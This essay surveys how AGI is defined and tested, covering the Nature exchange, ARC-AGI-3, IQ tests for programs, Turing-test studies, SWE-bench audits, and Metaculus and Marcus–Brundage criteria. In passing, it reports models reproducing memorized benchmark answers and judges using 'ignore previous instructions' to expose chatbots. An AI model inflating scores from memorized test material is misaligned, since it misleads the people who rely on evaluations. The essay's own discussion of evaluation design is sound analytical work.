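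In February 2026, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in *Nature* to Chen and colleagues' claim that language models already have general intelligence. Marcus published a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. The three argue that high scores on known tasks do not establish the robust, flexible competence that "AGI" originally meant. They find that current systems are unreliable when conditions change, transfer skills poorly without special preparation, and lack persistent goals.

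Critics who raise this objection also say that recent writers redefined AGI in economic terms. The history only partly supports them. Gubrud had already defined AGI by the jobs machines could take over, but Legg and Hutter's definition requires success in a wide range of environments.

Repeating a task is one way to measure reliability. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says the new Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions in a spreadsheet analysis test correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, its success rate on each attempt would be about 91 per cent. An employer who needs the right answer every time would care more about the lower figure.

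They also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell whether a photograph had people in it, even if they had never seen the photograph before. Nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. More recently, researchers had language models and human evaluators judge the reliability of news sources. The verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently.

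The news example is useful, but it also weakens the argument because the models' overconfidence was visible in their behaviour. The researchers found it by looking at more than the final verdicts, so a broader test can detect some differences that a narrow one misses. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) provides recordings of people thinking aloud while they play ARC-AGI-3 games, which researchers can compare with records of models playing the same games.

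Chen and colleagues had already answered the charge that models only repeat patterns from their training. They point out that models have solved new, unpublished mathematical problems, and argue that a hypothesis explains little if people revise it after each success to predict failure just beyond what machines can do at the time. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that the proofs mostly come from searching through and recombining known techniques. They may be right, but a lot of human mathematics works the same way, and they don't say what kind of proof would change their minds.

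Solving the unpublished problems is good evidence against memorisation but weaker evidence of learning, because a mathematician who solves a new problem often uses skills she already had. ARC-AGI-3 tests learning more directly, since the player has to discover the rules before there is any problem to solve.

Marcus responded to the Astra result on the day it came out. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the system impressive and felt vindicated that it built symbolic models of its surroundings, which he had long said AI needed. Astra's notes recorded objects, rules and plans in a compact code of its own. He thought the key question was how robust this ability was. He expected the system to have problems with open-ended tasks in the real world and to do better where answers are easy to verify. Later tests can prove him wrong because he predicted where the system should fail, though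 Chen and colleagues could call his response another retreat.

### Learning after deployment

Astra's training was over, so it presumably learned each game only through its notes and retained reasoning. This is still learning, because it didn't know the rules at the start of a game and played better than most people by the end. But it doesn't show that Astra could build up experience over months, which is closer to the ability on which Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero.

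Notes and long contexts can partly make up for this. A note can record that a client wants her invoices on Fridays, and a good summary can preserve the reasons for a decision. It is much harder to write down how to tell from a client's voice that she is about to leave, because people learn this through practice and often can't explain it. Notes also become harder to search as they accumulate, and a summary may leave out a detail that matters months later. Notes may be enough for work that depends on explicit facts and rules, but work that depends on judgement gained through long practice may also require changing the model.

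A system that has stopped learning can still be intelligent. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) distinguishes the useful structure a system already has from how efficiently it acquires more. A model that no longer learns after release has an acquisition efficiency of zero, but it can still use the structure it has.

The best-known human comparison is Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form new conscious long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953. He could hold a conversation, and he scored above average on an intelligence test. The psychologist Brenda Milner found that he got better over several days at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, although he didn't remember practising. Few people would say that he had lost his general intelligence, so general intelligence can't require remembering new facts from one day to the next. But he would have needed a great deal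 of help to carry out a four-month audit.

The comparison is imperfect because Molaison had learned normally for 27 years before the operation and could still acquire some skills afterwards. But a model has also learned a great deal before its release. If we accept that Molaison was still generally intelligent, we can't deny that a model is generally intelligent merely because it forgets between sessions. We can still require the model to learn something new within a session, as he could, and a criterion for whether it can replace workers can reasonably require it to retain what it learns.

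### Whether the high scores weaken the position

The third position combines a standard, that a general system must be able to learn new things efficiently, with a prediction that current AI can't. Astra's results are strong evidence against the prediction, at least for short games with clear goals. They aren't evidence against the standard, because good performance on a standard doesn't show that the standard is wrong.

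Learning is hard to test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that a criterion based on one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence. ARC Prize largely agrees. It repeated in September that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. The benchmark's games are predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world, and ARC Prize is already considering tests of open-ended innovation and self-improvement.

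If ARC Prize replaces every test that machines pass, the series can show that AGI has not arrived but never that it has. Chollet has suggested stopping when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This standard is demanding, but it could be met, because designers could try to find such tasks and fail.

They haven't run out yet. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a November 2026 test in which nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. Each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself before facing unfamiliar scenes. GPT-6 Astra, which had nearly perfect results in the ARC games, scored 46.1 out of 100. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest score, 71. No model got any laundry into the washing machine.

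This is a failure at an easy household task, but not clearly a failure to learn. The robots had persistent trouble gripping things, and in a separate experiment with real robotic arms, better control software raised Astra's success at standing bottles upright from five out of ten attempts to all ten. If testers published each model's score before practice, after five runs and after fifty, readers could distinguish a model that handles the robot badly but improves quickly from one that never improves.

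## What a test score shows about a machine

A high score is evidence that a machine has an ability only if the test measures that ability in machines. Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure, and a test can have it for some test-takers but not others. If a teacher reads words aloud for her class to write down, the results show how well most of the children spell, but a deaf child's result mainly shows how well he hears.

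### An IQ test taken by 960 lines of code

In *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, Sanghi and Dowe (2003) tested a program of about 960 lines on 12 IQ tests. It scored above 100, the human average, on eight of them and averaged 96 across all 12. The program was an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester.

The program searched each question for keywords. If it found "number" and "sequence", it checked whether the numbers rose by equal steps, doubled or followed some other common pattern, and then calculated the next one. For puzzles about missing parts of words, it went through a list of 25,143 words until one fitted. It couldn't handle pictures, compass directions or finding the odd one out, so Sanghi and Dowe gave it the marks that random guessing would earn on average. They also retyped most of the questions in a form it could read. Tests of language and general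 knowledge were harder for it, and its two lowest scores were 59 and 60.

Few people would conclude that this program had nearly average human intelligence. IQ testers can use a sample of tasks to predict how someone will do on others because people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on the rest. Suppose that scores on number series and reading comprehension, both on the IQ scale, have a correlation of 0.7, where 1 would mean that either score exactly determines the other. If a woman is 20 points above average on number series, we would expect her to be 14 points above average on comprehension (0.7 × 20). The same formula would predict that a program that is good at number series also reads well, even if it can only search for keywords.

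In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) explain why the prediction fails. A correlation is a property of a population, and machines don't form a natural one, since a programmer can write a program that solves the hard questions and fails the easy ones. IQ tests also leave out some abilities, such as following a conversation, because nearly everybody has them, but a machine may not. In people, success at completing series is a strong sign of general intelligence, yet series questions were among those the program answered most reliably.

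The two researchers were replying to Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, who in 2011 offered to create IQ tests for computers. They were certain that his colleagues could find questions that the average person could answer and the program couldn't. But if testers choose questions because machines fail them, the test mainly measures the difference between people and current machines, as do the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The testers would have to replace the questions whenever machines improved. The same worry applies to the ARC tests, although their designers also have a theory of what the tasks measure.

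Hernández-Orallo had earlier designed a test that defined each sequence's difficulty mathematically, by the length of the shortest program that could produce it. People's scores on the test correlated strongly with their IQ scores. The small program scored slightly higher than people did, so an exact definition of difficulty wasn't enough to make the test valid for machines.

### Whether models' scores rise and fall together

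Language models are a more promising population than programs in general because engineers build them in similar ways and give them many of the same tests. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and other researchers analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors, reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, explained most of the differences between models. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a single general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests, but left open whether it reflected intelligence or acquired expertise. Epoch AI later analysed benchmark scores and also found one main dimension of capability. A smaller second dimension distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were better at agentic tasks and worse at vision and mathematics than expected from their overall level.

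A common factor lets an employer use two models' scores on several benchmarks to predict which will do better on another of the same general kind. It is weaker evidence that the scores reflect a shared mental ability. Spending more on computing and data usually raises many scores at once, and so does buying practice material for every benchmark. A collection of hundreds of public models also probably includes many modified copies of a few originals, so it provides less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

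A common factor also wouldn't reveal an ability that every model lacks. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage on the ten-component list. If every model in a study scored zero, the memory scores wouldn't vary, so they couldn't correlate with anything, and the gap wouldn't show up in the analysis. Factor analysis explains differences among models, which may reveal little about how models differ from people.

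### What a judge can find out in five minutes

In Turing's imitation game, the judge can follow up on any answer that sounds wrong. Sanghi and Dowe think this is why the game is harder for a program than an IQ test, which anyone with a list of questions and answers can administer.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) describe experiments they first reported in 2025. They recruited 126 students and 158 online workers, who took turns as judges and as the human witnesses. A judge talked to a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes. Some models had instructions to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check that the judges were paying attention. The table shows how often judges picked each machine as the human.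 A judge who guessed at random would pick the machine half the time.

| Machine | Five-minute games | 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

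One objection is that a machine can pass by fooling the judges. Judges took ELIZA for the human in 23 per cent of its games, which gives the objection some support, although several did so because they thought an AI would never be so rude. Most judges didn't look for intelligence. They made small talk in 61 per cent of the games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs that a witness was human.

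Jones and Bergen suggest that the game measures humanlikeness, meaning how well a witness matches the judge's idea of a person. A model that solved a hard equation in two seconds would reveal that it was a machine, so it may have to hide some of its abilities to pass. The result, whether a pass or a failure, is therefore poor evidence about whether a model has broad expert competence. But a pass is direct evidence that a machine can take a stranger's place in a short chat without anyone noticing, which is what someone worried about fraud needs to know.

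The result also depends on the judges. Students were slightly better than online workers at telling GPT-4.5 from a person, perhaps because they could ask about campus life. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed the test in Finland, but adds that passing in one domain is not conclusive.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, object that nobody had followed Turing's instructions exactly. Turing set no time limit for his imitation game, and his benchmark was how often judges are wrong when a man pretends to be a woman. When Temtsin and colleagues ran the game without a time limit, only one judge in 37 games mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the person. The judges needed more than five minutes, so the researchers suspect that machines passed earlier tests because the games were short.

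Their experiment can't confirm this, because GPT-4-Turbo is older than the models that passed, and GPT-4o did badly without a persona even in five-minute games. Jones and Bergen's longer games test the suspicion better, and both models with a persona still passed. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5, but the model and the length of the game had both changed, so nobody can tell which caused the difference.

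### A conversation written in advance

Maudlin's look-up table argument is a version of one that the philosopher Ned Block made in 1981. Block imagined a machine whose programmers had written down every sensible conversation of a given length, so that it could pass Turing's game without working anything out. One reply is that no such table could fit in the universe. If so, a machine's size and speed are part of the evidence about whether it works out its answers.

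How much this reply rules out depends on the length of the game. Jones and Bergen limited messages to 300 characters, which allows about 10^429 different messages using 26 letters and a space. A cheating programmer wouldn't need an entry for each, because small talk is repetitive and many messages can receive the same reply. Suppose a judge has only 1,000 meaningfully different things to say at each turn. In a typical five-minute game, the judge sent about four messages to each witness, which gives 1,000^4, or a trillion, possible conversations. A large data centre could store that many short replies. In the 15-minute games, the judge sent about 11, which gives 10^33 conversations, far more than all the world's computers could store. A long and unpredictable interrogation is therefore much better evidence against prepared answers than a few minutes of small talk.

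Sanghi and Dowe mention a related proposal by Dowe and Hajek that a machine should have to pass the test and also hold its knowledge of the subject in compressed form. A rule for doubling takes less space than a list of every doubling series, and it works for series that nobody has listed. The compression requirement would exclude Block's machine but not the IQ program, which was very short and still useless outside a few kinds of puzzle, so the test must also cover a wide range of questions.

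### Two coding benchmarks with faulty marking

A test of the right ability can still give the wrong score. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software faults. For each one, a model sees a description of the fault and the existing code, and hidden tests check whether its repair works. OpenAI published the set in 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each problem, and developers widely used it to measure models' progress in programming.

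In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. The hidden tests for some problems required details missing from the description, such as a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. Others checked for features that the model had not been asked to add.

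These flaws make models look worse than they are, but memorization inflates their scores. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and each could reproduce the official repair or the exact wording of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it mentioned an option that the hidden tests required but the description left out, apparently memorized from the software's release notes.

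The flawed problems the audit found make up about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. A model that could neither guess nor remember the missing details should therefore score no more than about 84 per cent. *XYEval* recorded 90 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. If *XYEval*'s tasks were typical of the benchmark, some of that score probably came from something other than skill at repairing software.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and retracts the recommendation. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Models can score above 70 per cent despite the broken tasks because some of those tasks have tests that accept incomplete repairs. Nobody can correct the score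 by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

### Proposals for better tests

| Proposal | What it guards against | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Private or newly written tasks | answers from memory | faulty marking, which outsiders can't check if the tasks stay secret |
| Hostile questioning by experts | prepared answers and narrow tricks | fair comparison, because each system faces different questions |
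| Disclosure of training data and harness | hidden practice and hidden help | whether the test measures the right ability |

OpenAI favours tasks that experts write in private and trained reviewers mark as a whole, as in *GDPval*, although this is expensive. It also recommends protecting published tests with passwords and adding a distinctive line of text to the files, so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data. Secret tasks require readers to trust whoever holds them, which is harder to justify when a company is testing its own model. Examiners can avoid this by writing new tasks for each round and publishing them afterwards.

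Experts should find weaknesses that ordinary judges miss. In Jones and Bergen's games, the most accurate judges typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, though their accuracy may have come from general skill rather than these tactics. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology, paying judges for correct verdicts and letting them practise. Temtsin and colleagues instead turned away people with a background in computer science or philosophy, because Turing had said that the judge should not be an expert on machines. Ordinary judges can test whether a machine passes as a person among ordinary people, but judges who know where such machines usually fail are better for finding out what it can't do.

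Prompts and harnesses are easy to disclose, and knowing them can change how a reader understands a result. Adding a persona to the prompt raised GPT-4.5's score from 36 to 73 per cent. Companies are less willing to disclose training data, which is commercially valuable. Even a complete list of that data might not show that a model had seen a paraphrase of a test question.

Testing on new tasks is probably the most useful of these proposals for judging a claim of AGI, because a model can't have memorised a task written after its training ended. New tasks still need careful marking. SWE-bench Verified had flaws that three reviewers per problem failed to catch.

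### Whether a definition could settle a dispute

Better tests don't help if people disagree about what to test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* presents a framework, DAF-AGI, that rates definitions of AGI instead of machines. A definition gets a rating of low, partial or high on each of five questions:

- Can people turn it into a test and agree on the result?
- Does it require breadth across fields that are fixed before anyone sees the scores?
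- Does it specify whether the system must set its own goals?
- Does it specify the standard or group of people that the system has to match?
- Does the same rule keep its meaning over time?

The framework does not add up its ratings, because a total would hide the disagreements it is meant to reveal. OpenAI's charter gets "partial" on all five questions. The popular idea that a system is AGI if it beats people at many tasks gets "partial" for testability and "low" for breadth, goals and comparison. A separate, unscored audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who declares that a system qualifies, who can check or appeal that decision, and who can change the rule.

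J. E. Aguilera Briones, the framework's author, then applies several kinds of definition to the claim that the systems of 2024 and 2025 were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance support the claim. Those based on levels of capability, psychological profiles or efficient learning do not, and economic definitions require evidence that machines can replace workers. The comparison shows that people can agree about what a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI, but it doesn't establish which definition is right.

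The ratings also assume that a definition's purpose is to settle public disputes. Aguilera Briones accepts that a regulator who wants an early warning could reasonably prefer a definition that gives more false alarms. A more serious limitation is that one person chose the definitions, rated them and ran the demonstration, so nobody knows yet whether independent raters would agree.

The audit's questions are also useful for benchmarks. OpenAI selected the problems in SWE-bench Verified, sold models it tested on them, and published the audit that discredited the benchmark. Its findings may all be correct, and they were unflattering to its own GPT-5.2, but they would be more convincing if an independent group had confirmed them.

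### General over which tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that a claim that a system is general, with no range of tasks attached, is undefined rather than false. To make the claim meaningful, someone has to specify the set of tasks, how often each occurs, how to measure success, and what resources the system may use. One way to measure generality is then an average:

*G* = the average of Π(*τ*, *A*; *B*) over tasks *τ* drawn from the distribution *μ*

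Here *A* is the system, *μ* is the mix of tasks, *B* is the system's budget of computation, memory, practice, time and tools, and Π is how well the system does on a task within that budget. Suppose a system scores 95 on every office task and 20 on every household task. If 90 per cent of the tasks are office work, its average is 87.5. If half are office work, its average is 57.5, although the system hasn't changed.

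A stricter measure is the highest score that a system reaches on at least a given share of the tasks. If the share is 90 per cent, the system above gets 95 on the first mix. If office work falls from 90 to 89 per cent of the tasks, the system's score drops to 20. Majumdar proves more generally that arbitrarily small changes in the mix can make a system lose its status as AGI. This matters most when a rule has a sharp cut-off and a system is close to it. An average is much more stable, since replacing 1 per cent of the tasks can't move it by more than one point out of 100.

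Majumdar applies the argument to people as well. Human abilities suit the surroundings and culture people grow up in, so "human-level" doesn't describe competence at every possible task either. The term is still useful, just as "tall" is relative but clear once people know whether the subject is children or basketball players. But anyone who calls a machine general has to be ready to say which tasks they mean.

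The paper also argues that no computer program, including an AI judging itself, can recognise every AGI without ever approving a system that isn't one. The argument relies on results related to Turing's proof about whether programs finish. A test can still be useful if it makes some errors. If a system succeeds on 900 of 1,000 tasks drawn at random from a stated range, its true success rate over that range is probably within about two percentage points of 90%. The estimate doesn't apply to tasks outside the range.

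## Criteria written for forecasts, bets and contracts

Anyone who bets on AGI, or signs a contract that mentions it, has to specify the tasks in advance, because someone will have to decide who was right. A judge can't use a phrase like "most cognitive tasks" to decide who owes money, though it may be clear enough for an essay.

### Two Metaculus questions

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast events. One of its questions asks when the first "weakly general AI" will appear, and a harder one asks about the first "general AI system". The weak question originally used a stronger term in its title, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?* Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has a copy of the harder question that keeps its older wording, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*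 Each question has four conditions.

| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Questions | score 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge or a similar test | average 90% on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject |
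| Mathematics or programming | reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from pictures of the pages | solve 90% of the interview-level problems in the programming benchmark APPS at the first attempt |
| Action | explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions, using a robot |

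(A Winograd schema is a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", and the system has to say what "it" refers to.)

A single unified system must meet all four conditions. It should be able to explain its answer to an exam question, for example, or say what it is doing while it plays. A developer therefore can't join an exam program to an Atari program and call the result general, or combine the successes of different models. Blockchain News reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, said in February 2026 that models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4 had met every weak condition except the Atari game. whybyfire's *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* gives the same count. Newer models can presumably pass the exams that older ones passed, but someone still has to show one system meeting all four conditions.

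The exam conditions look easy now, since a model that solves research-level mathematics problems should be able to do school mathematics. The original question allowed fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data, so that a pass would reflect mathematical ability rather than practice. Metaculus later dropped this limit, which makes a pass weaker evidence of ability. However, developers now train models on so much of the internet that hardly anyone could prove a model met the limit.

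The weak question's conversation condition depends on the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that no longer takes place and whose silver medal nobody ever won. Someone judging the question therefore has to decide which performance would have won the medal. Metaculus resolved a separate question about the medal, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), as "Ambiguous". *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the conversation condition was always the hardest of the four, because it is the only one with an opponent. Models have passed short Turing tests, but forecasters can reasonably disagree about whether those were hard enough.

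The 100-hour limit on *Montezuma's Revenge* seems intended to test how efficiently a system learns. But players have written guides to this game since the 1980s, so a language model's training data might already include the locations of the keys. The unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 are a better test of the same ability.

Forecasts for the weak question have moved later while models have improved. The median was October 2025 when Manifold users opened a related market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* By the end of August 2025 it was April 2027, according to Metaculus's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). In July 2026 it was August 2028, according to Metaculus's list of AGI questions. Forecasters probably chose later dates because they doubt that anyone will soon run the remaining tests on one system and convince Metaculus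 that it passed.

A question with several conditions resolves only when a system meets all of them, and the last one met may have little to do with general intelligence. If each of four conditions had an independent 80 per cent chance of being met by a certain date, the chance of meeting all four would be 41 per cent. Abilities tend to improve together, so the true figure would be higher, but one odd condition can still delay resolution for years.

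The knowledge and programming conditions in the harder question look easy, which leaves the model car and the two-hour conversation as the harder conditions. The car is a good test of a robot's dexterity, but a system that could do every office job might fail it because of clumsy hands. The conversation may partly test company policy, because a judge could identify even a very intelligent machine by asking for something its developers had trained it to refuse.

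Metaculus has also relaxed the knowledge condition. According to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, by March 2026 it required only the 90 per cent average and no longer the minimum of 75 per cent in every subject. A system could now score zero in five of the 57 subjects and still pass by averaging 98.7 per cent in the rest, which is strange for a test of breadth. But a minimum in every subject could exclude a competent system because one subject's answer key contains a few errors.

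Developers can also resolve either question by stating confidently and credibly that their system meets the conditions. Greg Brockman's remark that "we're there" wouldn't be enough, because he would have to say that the system meets the specific conditions, such as being able to assemble the Ferrari.

Even a system that met every condition might not seem like AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the possibility of a rigid model that passes but can't create truly new abilities for itself. Bettors gave a 76 per cent chance that the harder question was too weak, though only seven people bet and the market's creator decides the outcome.

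### Barnett's two-hour conversation

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, replaced the list of conditions with one difficult conversation. In his Metaculus question, an AI has to pass a Turing test that is long, informed and adversarial:

- Long means that the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours.
- Informed means that all the judges, and all the people the AI competes with, have expert knowledge of current AI and how it fails.
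- Adversarial means that the judges do their best to expose the AI, and the other participants do their best to prove that they are human.

The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20 per cent of the human participants. With five human participants, at least half of the judges would have to rank the AI above just one of them. This threshold is low, but the test conditions are much harder than a few minutes of small talk with students.

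One bettor in Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* thinks anything less than a true AGI is unlikely to pass such a test. Another calls it useless because many humans would fail if the examiners really tried. This objection is weaker against Barnett's version, in which the AI only has to do better than some of the people under the same questioning, so its task gets easier if people often seem inhuman.

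A better objection is that a highly capable system could fail because it is bad at impersonation. This objection also applies to short Turing tests. Passing would be strong evidence of general intelligence, at least in conversation, but failing would be much weaker evidence against it.

Barnett's test should stay useful longer than an exam, because judges who know how the systems of the day fail will ask different questions in 2030 than in 2026. But someone has to recruit the experts and organise the test, and Metaculus administrators still have to decide whether it was well designed.

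### A bet on ten tasks

After Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, Gary Marcus replied by citing the criteria from a bet, as AGI Society notes. He had made it on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot, know when to laugh, and answer questions about the characters and their motives.
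2. Read a new novel and answer similar questions, including about what the text only implies.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of the length and quality of those in the *New York Times*, without obvious inventions.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
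6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or from talking to a non-expert, without just joining existing libraries together.
7. Write fiction and non-fiction books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same terms.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same terms.
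10. Convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a symbolic form that a computer can check.

If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage would have to be about 91 per cent sure of winning to expect to break even. But both men promised to donate their amounts whoever wins, so the winner in effect chooses where all $22,000 goes. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning.

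Marcus and Brundage agree that eight passes would be strong evidence of generality. They say four of the tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, two need human experts, and four push the limits of the most proficient people. The four for ordinary adults are presumably the first four, though these include writing an obituary for the *New York Times*, which few adults could do.

A system that did everything except tasks 7, 8 and 9 would have only seven passes, so to reach eight it would still have to write a prize-worthy book or screenplay, or make a great discovery. Forrester objects in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that several of the tasks describe superintelligence rather than AGI. The criticism is fair if the rule is meant as a minimum for AGI, since almost nobody could pass eight of the tasks. It doesn't affect Marcus and Brundage's claim, which is only that eight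 passes would be strong evidence of AGI.

They also anticipated several disputes. Ten separate systems can't divide the tasks among them, but developers may adapt a system to a task, just as a person might watch films before writing one. A task counts if it is feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has done it. A panel that both men accept will decide, and it has broad discretion and can take months if necessary.

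The mathematics task was still too vague. After objections, Marcus and Brundage limited it to proofs that rely on theorems already in formal libraries, or on theorems close to those, and set a test of 20 papers from different areas, all of which the system must convert correctly. A system with a 95 per cent chance of converting each paper correctly would pass only 36 per cent of the time.

The panel has not yet ruled, but others have judged some of the tasks. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, thought at the end of 2025 that AI could "perhaps" pass the reading task but could not pass any four of the ten, though that assessment is now old. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's statement of August 2026 that Astra had converted its own proofs into Lean, a language that lets computers check them. He cautions that a valid Lean proof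 may not prove exactly what its author says it does. Converting other people's papers is also a different task, because the writers may have skipped steps that seemed obvious to them.

In September, an enthusiast had Astra play the puzzle game *Portal* to the end in about 24 hours. The game paused while the model thought, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. *Portal* came out in 2007, and people have published many solutions. The ARC games were new to Astra but much simpler than most commercial games. Together the two results make the fourth task look achievable, though the judges would have to decide what "almost any" game means. The evidence on programming is less direct. Claude's translation of Bun was far longer than 10,000 lines, but the old program served as the description, an expert supervised the work, and the result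 had bugs.

### Broader definitions and the dates they produce

Other forecasters have used definitions of broad competence instead of lists. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asks when AI will be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI Impacts, a research group, asks about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks respondents to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would use them.

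The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a milestone based on one ability, programming. Its "automated coder" could take over all the programming at a leading AI company. The group's earlier report *AI 2027* had a similar milestone, the "superhuman coder", which could do any coding task that the best engineer at such a company does, but much faster and more cheaply.

| Milestone | Who made the forecast, and when | Condition | Median |
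|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | about 1,800 Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | none | August 2028 |
| First general AI system | about 1,900 Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | none | October 2032 |
| Automated coder | Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, 2025 | median value for every setting in his model | May 2031 |
| Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, April–May 2026 | AGI arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
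| The same | Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 2026 | AGI arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| High-level machine intelligence | 2,778 AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, 2023 | science continues without major disruption | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | the same AI Impacts survey | science continues without major disruption | 2116 |

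The institute's figures are from its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and AI Impacts' figures are from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024). Lifland's date, which Taylor records, is the one his model produces when every setting is at his median value, and it may differ from his median date. The model's date may also now be too late, because in April 2026 Lifland and his colleagues estimated that AI agents' time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, faster than the long-term trend.

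The medians of the two Metaculus questions are a little over four years apart. The questions have roughly the same audience, and the harder one adds a robot, a longer conversation and harder exams, so most of the gap is probably due to their different definitions. But the medians aren't very stable. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* shows that the harder question's median moved from April 2033 on 26 February 2026 to September 2032 less than three weeks later.

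Lifland's model also dates each stage separately. It puts a superhuman AI researcher in March 2032, ten months after the automated coder, and superintelligence in July 2034. These dates add a time estimate to the argument that a system able to write software could acquire the remaining abilities. Someone who thinks research judgement is harder to learn than programming would expect a longer gap between the coder and the researcher.

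In the AI Impacts survey, researchers expected full automation of labour 69 years later than high-level machine intelligence. This gap is harder to explain by differences in definition. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. The two milestones are therefore nearly the same, but the wording changed the answer by decades. The researchers may have read one question as being about abilities and the other as being about real jobs, although both were meant to be about feasibility.

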